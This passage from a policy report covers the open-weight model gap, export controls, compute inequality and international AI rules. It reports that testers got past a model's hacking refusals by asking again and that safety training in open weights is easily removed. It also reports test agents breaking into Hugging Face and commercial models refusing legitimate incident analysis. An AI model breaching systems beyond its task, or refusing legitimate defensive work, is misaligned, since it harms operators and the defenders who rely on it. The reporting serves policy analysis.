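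Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't score them. In October 2025 Epoch had put the average lag since 2023 at three months. Open models have kept up with a fast-moving frontier without narrowing the gap.

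The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, against six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The tests were of two kinds:

- On 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
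- In a simulated company network, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse than that.

The simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI treats the results from them as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also warns against drawing conclusions beyond hacking or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

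Later tests support that caution. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, beat GLM-5.2. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest closed models. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

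A lag in months also doesn't show how much higher the leader scores at any moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model that June scored 60.

A lag of four months may not prevent a monopoly. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a lag of 60 days, half as long, was enough for the leader to win. Bostrom's careful leader needed six months to finish its controls, and the actual leader has less than four, because its closed rivals are closer behind than the open models are. The 60 days and the six months are invented numbers, but they show that a lag of a few months may be too long to protect the followers and still too short to let the leader slow down.

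The best open models come from China and the best closed ones from the United States, so the lag between open and closed models largely reflects the gap between those two countries, and China's releases do not in themselves narrow it. The change is clearest for other countries. A country with no frontier laboratory can now run a model that is months rather than years behind the best closed ones, if it has the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. The open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

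### Why followers give models away

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the Chinese open releases as the strategy of fast followers. These companies gave up income by publishing their models' weights and designs, but they gained trust, name recognition and users abroad, which newcomers would otherwise struggle to get in a market with established American suppliers.

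Meta made a similar commercial case for its Llama models, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). It said business customers want to adapt a model, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and it acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on its model. Commey adds that a release can undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

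China wants to rely less on foreign technology, and it promotes open-source communities and AI skills abroad, especially in poorer countries. The United States wants its partners to adopt American chips, models and software together. Open models appeal to the countries that receive them because no supplier can alter or withdraw a copy that runs on their own hardware, but these countries still depend on the supplier for the next version.

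Most of these motives weaken when a company takes the lead, because it no longer needs to give its product away to get noticed and has more revenue to lose. Setting a standard might still be worthwhile, but a company can do that with a slightly older model and keep its best one private. OpenAI does roughly this. It sells access to its frontier models, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss. The larger version of gpt-oss scored about 141 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150.

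No Chinese company has yet taken the overall lead, so nobody knows whether Chinese companies would keep releasing open models if one did. There are some signs that they wouldn't. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored higher than any open model on Epoch's list, without its weights. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had also withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. But the Chinese government had already proposed new export controls, so Alibaba may have been responding to regulators rather than to its own success.

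### What Washington and Beijing allow

The US government's AI action plan of July 2025 supports open models, and a national security memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit a mission. The government tries to slow China's AI development mainly by restricting access to advanced chips. Commey observes that these controls may delay the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. American support for open models can help both defenders at home and rivals abroad.

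The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework did not cover open models at the time. If so, it left out the models that nobody can withdraw. However, CAISI has separately tested some open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, for hacking ability.

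China's position has shifted during 2026. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Nine days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading that line alone, because Xi then called for "security and controllability". In August, Webster thought Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them.

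On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists criteria that would bring a model under the controls:

- its developer trained it on what China classes as important data, meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety;
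- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has two trillion parameters or more;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

Press accounts differ on how these criteria combine. The limit on parameters would matter sooner than the one on computation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations.

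China's draft AI export controls would exempt open-source technology that is already public, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Exporters of other open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. But installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

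One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any transfer of the listed technologies before it happens. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the list had required this. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The ministries took comments on the rest until 15 November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

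Under the ranking criterion, a Chinese model would face more control because it had become a leading model, whatever its maker preferred. Chinese developers might therefore stop releasing their best models openly once they take the lead. A foreign government that builds its services on Chinese open models can keep the models it has, but it can't count on getting better ones.

### Whom does withholding delay?

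Suppose a laboratory has a powerful model and keeps the weights private to stop a hostile state from using them. That state may steal the weights, train its own model on the original's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use another country's release. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has few such options. Commey's paper is a mathematical model of this problem. It has three groups of users:

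- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes if the laboratory withholds the model.
- Opportunistic attackers lack the means to do that, and become more numerous when access is easy.
- Defenders are the many separate organisations that protect their own and other people's systems.

The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders an early copy and publish later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with hardly any. Commey assumes that a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. After *t* years, the chance that it is still waiting is e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release benefits a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting, so the capability that release adds is

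*q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the result after one year for Commey's baseline rates, with the model equally useful to both sides, and for two of his counterexamples.

| Case | Adversary's rate | Defenders' rate | Added to adversary | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary finds substitutes slightly faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
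| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversary is faster, but the model is five times as useful to it | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Withholding a model's weights hurts defenders more than adversaries when the model is about equally useful to both and the adversaries have better ways around the restriction. The same reasoning applies to an allied country without a frontier laboratory and a rival state that has one. But most allies can buy access to closed American models, so keeping the weights private delays them only in uses that the supplier refuses or can't support.

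Such refusals do happen. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is a single case, and a supplier could solve the problem without publishing its model, for instance through an emergency mode for identified responders, which Commey also suggests.

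That withholding delays the wrong people is not enough to make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers had almost no other route to the model, so they gain nearly its full value. In a simplified version of the model, Commey compares broad release with control and finds that release is better when

λ/(λ + ρ) > θ.

λ is the rate at which the adversary finds substitutes, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. The left side is the share of the discounted future in which the adversary would have the capability even without release. θ is the net loss from release if the adversary had no other route, divided by all the harm it could do with the capability from today onwards. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at one half, release is better if the adversary would on average find a substitute within about 2.9 years. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists would do great damage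 or the permanent losses are large, control is better however resourceful the adversary is.

Giving defenders an early copy helps only if they finish protecting themselves before the public release and before the adversary finds a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders with a one-year head start would manage this about 70 per cent of the time. With eleven days, the interval between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights, they would manage it about 7 per cent of the time. If defenders are slow and the adversary is quick, even a year may give them only an 11 per cent chance.

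Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 per cent. He chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms, so these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent, almost level with that for publishing with safeguards.

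Two of his assumptions limit what the model can show about rivalry between states. The first is that each group searches for a substitute independently, whereas a single foreign release can give adversaries and defenders the same AI system on the same day. Withholding a comparable system after that delays neither of them much, except where defenders can't afford the hardware. The second is that the system is already built, and the only question is who should have it. The model therefore can't be used to answer Bostrom's main objection, that expecting open release changes how carefully everyone builds the next system.

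### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and switch the model off. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. A developer can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI barely needed to do so in its own tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work at all.

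Misuse is the main objection to open release, and it is no longer hypothetical. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In the same month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

Supporters of open release point out that the same models help defenders. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In Commey's terms, they disagree about how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Commey says nobody has measured this, so neither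 of them can yet claim to have the evidence.

A common reply to the objection is tiered release, in which a developer tests each model for dangerous abilities and uses the results to decide how openly to release it. OpenAI tried this on a small scale in 2019, when it waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 before publishing the largest version. Before it published gpt-oss, it trained the model further in the way an attacker might and tested the result. That is a better test than trying the model as released, because it shows what others could turn the model into. Commey would also have the developer work out which groups would gain most from the release, since two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if comparable weights are already available for only one of them.

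Chinese companies began to do something similar in 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Yet Epoch later used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. A review before release can reduce the danger, but a company can't take the model back if its reviewers miss something.

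Tiered release has a further weakness when several countries publish models. If each developer considers only how much risk its model adds to what is already available, every release can look acceptable because the one before it was nearly as dangerous. The total risk can then rise substantially without anyone deciding to accept it. One country's caution also achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model a few months later. To avoid this, governments would need to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

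### What 21 Asia-Pacific economies endorsed

The United States and China took part in a meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 that touched on the subject but produced no such agreement. APEC is a forum of 21 economies that works by consensus and can't bind its members. In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), ministers encouraged members to "support open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance", while respecting data protection and intellectual property. Participants in an APEC forum on AI repeated the wording the next day.

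The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* reports that China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, who chaired the meeting, called the ministers' statement the first APEC statement on AI to secure cooperation on open source at ministerial level. The US and China disagree about much of AI policy, so even a shared preference has some value. But in the same statement the ministers acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI, and they didn't define "strong security assurance".

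The ministers didn't say whether the developer or an independent tester should provide the assurance, or whether one government should accept another's results. They also didn't set a level of danger above which a developer should keep the weights private. It is unclear how a developer could provide assurance "through development and deployment", as they wanted, when people it doesn't know will alter and run the model. Z.ai could say that GLM-5.3 qualifies because of its security review, and another government could cite the Firefox attacks to exclude it.

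Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told the newspaper that the phrase gives governments that are hesitant about open models, but want to test and use them, a way to do so. A government could also cite the phrase to keep out a rival's models on security grounds. The Chengdu wording is compatible with both American support for open models and the export controls that China proposed three months later.

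China had a chance to take the matter further when it hosted APEC's leaders in Shenzhen in November. Cooperativa's *Seguridad energética y cadenas de suministro, claves en la declaración final* (2026) reports that AI regulation was one of the two subjects China was expected to press, but the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion in their joint declaration.

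## What would a level playing field between nations require?

Governments that ask for a level playing field in AI may mean any of four things. They may want similar resources, such as chips, data, skilled people and electricity. They may want similar safety rules, so that no country can attract developers by being lax. They may want fair terms of trade, so that companies can buy and sell on the same conditions wherever they are based. Or they may want an equal voice when states write the rules.

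These aims conflict with one another. Free trade in chips does little to equalise resources, because the richest buyers take most of the chips. A common safety rule can increase the advantage of richer developers. If every developer must spend $5 million on tests before releasing a model, the rule adds 0.5 per cent to the budget of a $1 billion project and 50 per cent to that of a $10 million one. Giving countries an equal voice might produce rules that the leaders ignore, since countries without a frontier laboratory could easily outvote the few that have one. A country that refuses to sell chips to states it considers dangerous abandons equal terms of trade.

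Similar resources would be hard to define, let alone achieve. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 positions a country might hold. Swiss companies have links to nine of the recorded positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies have a link to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link gives a government control. No country holds the whole supply chain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States depends on Taiwan, which China claims.

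### How unevenly compute is spread

Compute is the resource that governments can most easily count and withhold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent everywhere else. The estimate uses customs records of where chips and servers go and data on domestic production, so China's share includes chips it makes itself. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, which gives the United States roughly 30 times as much compute per person as China and more than 70 times the average elsewhere.

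Customs records are only as accurate as traders' declarations. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI separately estimated that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

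Another method is to add up the performance of the large computing clusters that researchers know about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and put the American share at around 75 per cent and the Chinese share at around 15 per cent in March 2025. This method misses clusters that owners don't disclose, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The two methods agree well on the United States but less well on China.

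ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two further estimates. One adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. The other works backwards from the compute that China's models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of Stanford HAI's global figure of 17.1 million. But ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how much Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

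A country's share of the world's chips doesn't show who can use them. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company and have Chinese customers. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. A census of public cloud services, cited in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

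### Free weights without the chips

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each installation of Kimi K3. An imaginary country in the Compute South that owns 640 suitable chips could therefore run ten installations, while a rival with 64,000, a tiny fraction of the American total, could run a thousand.

Suppose a poorer country has 10 installations of an AI model and its rival has 1,000. Both want to search the software in their power grids, banks and ministries for weaknesses, which would take one installation 10,000 days. If the work divides evenly, the rival finishes in ten days. The poorer country needs 1,000 days, nearly three years, and can use the model for nothing else in the meantime. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, free weights have cut the poorer country's lag to zero but left it with a very long defence time. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the poorer country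 loses even though it has the same AI model as its attacker.

The country could rent chips abroad, but it would then depend on a foreign company and on the government that licenses that company's hardware. It had hoped to avoid this dependence by choosing an open model.

### How the American controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Sending a listed chip to certain countries, or to a company based in one of them, requires a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls still apply after the chip is first sold, so a foreign owner may need permission to transfer it.

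In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend this into what Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls a "global rationing system". The AI Diffusion Rule would have given a group of close allies almost free access to American chips and denied them to China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargo. Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

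Washington meanwhile relaxed its policy on some older chips. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
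- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Few chips reached China at first, partly because of Beijing. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they held off on buying after guidance from Beijing. China wanted to support its domestic chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

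Sales later picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it was no longer shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. Nvidia gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and did not yet have permission to enter mainland China.

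One day earlier, BIS had released a rule on remote access to chips outside China. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in a third country and use them over the internet. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies from China and the other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

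Suppliers can't easily get round the limit by splitting a contract, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator whose chips are already abroad must get permission before it starts to provide this much computing to a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

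The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will end up in China, and for most sales to the United Arab Emirates. The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and it may also be challenged in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on the subject, apparently because it thought one was needed.

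### Whom do the controls hold back?

The security case starts from the fact that a rival can copy a model in an afternoon, but somebody has to make and deliver each chip it gets. If AI can help to design weapons or break into networks, a state with fewer chips can do less of both. The controls may also preserve a lead, which a careful developer could use to make its systems safer. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in 2025, said the Diffusion Rule would keep the best technology from adversaries while the United States continued to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries".

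Nvidia argued that keeping American chips out of China would help its Chinese competitors, but so far they haven't come close to replacing it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. These figures suggest that the controls work, but not as their designers intended, because a third of China's compute may have leaked through them. ChinaTalk, which favours closer monitoring of cloud companies, admits that nobody can measure the controls' success without a credible count.

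The November rule is a good example for critics who argue that the controls entrench inequality. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies based in the United States don't need the new licences for the five countries as long as they report every month. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Brazil with advanced chips while a Brazilian company waits for permission. The exemption has a security reason, since Washington can more easily punish an American company if its chips are diverted, but it also means that compute in Brazil will tend to belong to foreign companies.

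The list of embargoed countries also includes many that could not compete with the United States in AI, such as Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few companies there could afford to rent 750 advanced chips, so the limit has little effect on them for now, but it would apply to any that grew large enough. Chip designers are affected too. Holland & Knight points out that those based in Israel, an American ally, can't qualify for one of the two routes to automatic approval.

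The rule requires a licence but is not a ban, and it is too new to know how many licences BIS will refuse or delay. Its critics are more persuasive on fairness, but the $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures strengthens the government's case on diversion. Applying the rule equally to all owners in the five countries would address much of the complaint about fairness while still guarding against diversion.

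### Schemes to narrow the gap

Governments can narrow the gap by buying compute together. The European Union does this through EuroHPC, a joint body that buys supercomputers and allots time on them to researchers and companies from its member states. India instead subsidises chip rental from private operators for researchers and start-ups. In 2024 it approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for its whole AI programme, which is about half of what Chinese customers paid Nvidia for Hopper chips in a single quarter.

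Pooling helps most with large, occasional jobs. If ten countries with 64 chips each pool them, each can use all 640 for five weeks a year and finish a job that would take most of a year on its own 64. If they all need the model every day, pooling doesn't help, because the total number of chips is the same. They also have to trust the country that hosts the machines. A shared centre in Southeast Asia might also need US licences for its chips, because Cambodia and Myanmar are on the embargo list. It would need them if it provided companies from either country with more than the threshold.

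Training programmes cost less and raise fewer security worries. China already promotes AI skills in poorer countries. With modest hardware, skilled people can adapt an open model to a local language or secure a hospital's computers. But they can also move abroad, and a country that trains engineers without giving them anything to work on may lose them to laboratories elsewhere.

The United States prefers to sell AI to other countries, through its American SI Exports Program. The program was previously called the American AI Exports Program, and was renamed because the US government calls AI "super intelligence". On 16 November 2026, the day that BIS released its new rule, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies to take part. Each had to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list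 of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and that chosen packages will get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without the full package.

This could bring chips to countries that have few, but the Commerce Department selects the packages by other criteria, which Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out. A package automatically meets the test for American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. A proposal must also name its target markets and explain how it serves American interests there. The case is stronger where a buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology, so a poor country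 that neither the United States nor China is trying to win over has little to gain.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the programme will mostly approve deals that companies would make anyway. If so, it would add nothing to what other countries have. It is too early to judge the programme by its deliveries, and the benefits announced so far are help with licences, introductions and loans rather than a promised amount of compute. The United States also organises its partners through a larger grouping, Pax Silica, and China does the same through the World AI Cooperation Organization.

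### Is parity safer?

All of this assumes that a more equal world would be calmer, but scholars of international relations have long disagreed about that. Balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern advocate is Kenneth Waltz, holds that parity deters war because a state is tempted to attack when it expects to win easily, and between equals neither side can expect that. Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that a clear hierarchy is more peaceful because the weaker state can't win and the stronger one doesn't need to fight. On this view, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leader, because the challenger may think it can now win, or the leader may attack before it loses its advantage.

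Suppose, for example, that two states, a leader and a follower, divide something worth 1 this year and again next year. The leader would win a war today with probability 0.8, the winner would take everything in both years, and war damage would reduce each side's total by 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the leader. By next year the follower will have caught up, and the leader's chance of winning will be only 0.5. The follower will then need to offer no more than 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to keep the peace. Even if the follower gives the leader everything this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the leader, so it attacks.

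If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, peace could be worth 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 to the leader, and the follower could offer it enough to prevent an attack. A slow change is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one. A reliable agreement also makes a change less dangerous, because the leader attacks only when it can't count on the follower to be generous next year. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon, who doubts that AI can cancel nuclear deterrence, helped develop the idea in the 1990s.

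Nuclear weapons make attacking less attractive. If war lowers each side's payoff by 1 instead of 0.1, attacking is worth 0.6, while peace can be worth at least 1. The leading nation may still use less destructive means to stop a rival from catching up, such as chip controls. These avoid the danger of a closing gap, but they leave the follower expecting to fall further behind, and Katzke and Futerman expect it to attack in that situation. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo.

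The two theories are easier to reconcile than they look, since one is mostly about states that are already equal in power and the other, power-transition theory, is mostly about states that are becoming equal. China's best models are only months behind those of the United States, but in compute the two countries are currently neither equal nor getting closer, as Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's. The danger that power-transition theory describes would arise if something closed the gap quickly, such as a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking or a sudden end to the export controls. Parity would also be risky, because a narrow lead leaves the leader less time for safety.

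Deterrence doesn't require full equality. Britain and France have only a small fraction as many nuclear warheads as Russia, but they deter attack because they have enough to retaliate. Similarly, a country may need only enough compute to defend its networks against AI-assisted attacks in time, which could be far less than the leader has. Giving Brazil or Kenya that much wouldn't threaten anyone's lead. The main dangers are that the chips could end up with one of the leaders, or that the help could prompt a state that had stayed out of the race to join it.

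### Unequal developers in a simulation

One simulation seems to favour inequality. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models developers who compete in pairs for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances slowly. An unsafe one advances faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. One set of the study's values has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work and a 50 per cent risk of disaster. With these values, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows, leaving out small earnings along the way.

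| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When every developer competes with every other, and developers tend to copy those who do well, unsafe development takes over. The same happens when each competes with just four neighbours on a grid.

In the unequal version, a few developers, called hubs, compete with many others, while most compete with only a few. Unsafe development becomes less common under nearly all the conditions that Cimpeanu and colleagues tried, probably because hubs have high total scores and their competitors copy them. An unsafe hub with 40 competitors is soon copied by all of them and then scores about 40 × 37.5 = 1,500 per round. A safe hub whose competitors have copied it scores about 2,000, so safe hubs tend to last.

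When Cimpeanu and colleagues then divided each developer's score by its number of competitors, which removes the advantage of being a hub, most of the improvement disappeared. They also made some hubs always develop safely. In short races, this made many other developers safe too. In long races, a single permanently safe hub among 1,000 developers was usually enough to make everyone safe, but it also stifled useful innovation where the risk was low. Inequality also sometimes makes unsafe development more common in long races, even when safety would be better for all.

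They conclude that regulators could make use of inequality "among firms and nations" by concentrating on a few influential participants. This is plausible for firms, but the model offers very little support for applying it to nations, because its developers differ in how many rivals they have, not in their chips, money or weapons. Each developer follows one of two fixed strategies and can't respond to what a particular rival does. A disaster hurts only the developers who took the risk, so the model leaves out the danger that a reckless country poses to a careful one. Safety spreads in the model because hundreds of small developers copy successful neighbours, whereas the United States and China have only each other to watch, and neither is much inclined to copy the other's caution.

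## What does the OECD contribute, and where does its influence end?

Governments that want fairer competition in AI often ask for common rules, and they first agreed on some at the OECD. The organisation was founded in 1961 and has 38 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union, but not China, Russia, India or Brazil. Member countries' officials meet in committees to compare policies and draft standards, and a staff in Paris collects statistics and writes reports for them.

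The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has no legal force. The Council, on which all members sit, could have adopted a Decision instead, which binds every member that doesn't abstain. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to keep it. Countries outside the OECD can adhere too. White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 adhering governments, members included, in July 2021.

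A committee of national officials writes guidance on the principles and reports to the Council on how countries apply them. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that governments were implementing the principles, although it was in effect assessing its own members' work. The next report is due by 2029. A government that ignores the principles faces, at worst, awkward questions from other governments.

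### What the principles cover

The principles grew out of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that Japan proposed in 2016 that the G7 study AI, and that the G7 passed the work to the OECD. A group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the principles in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

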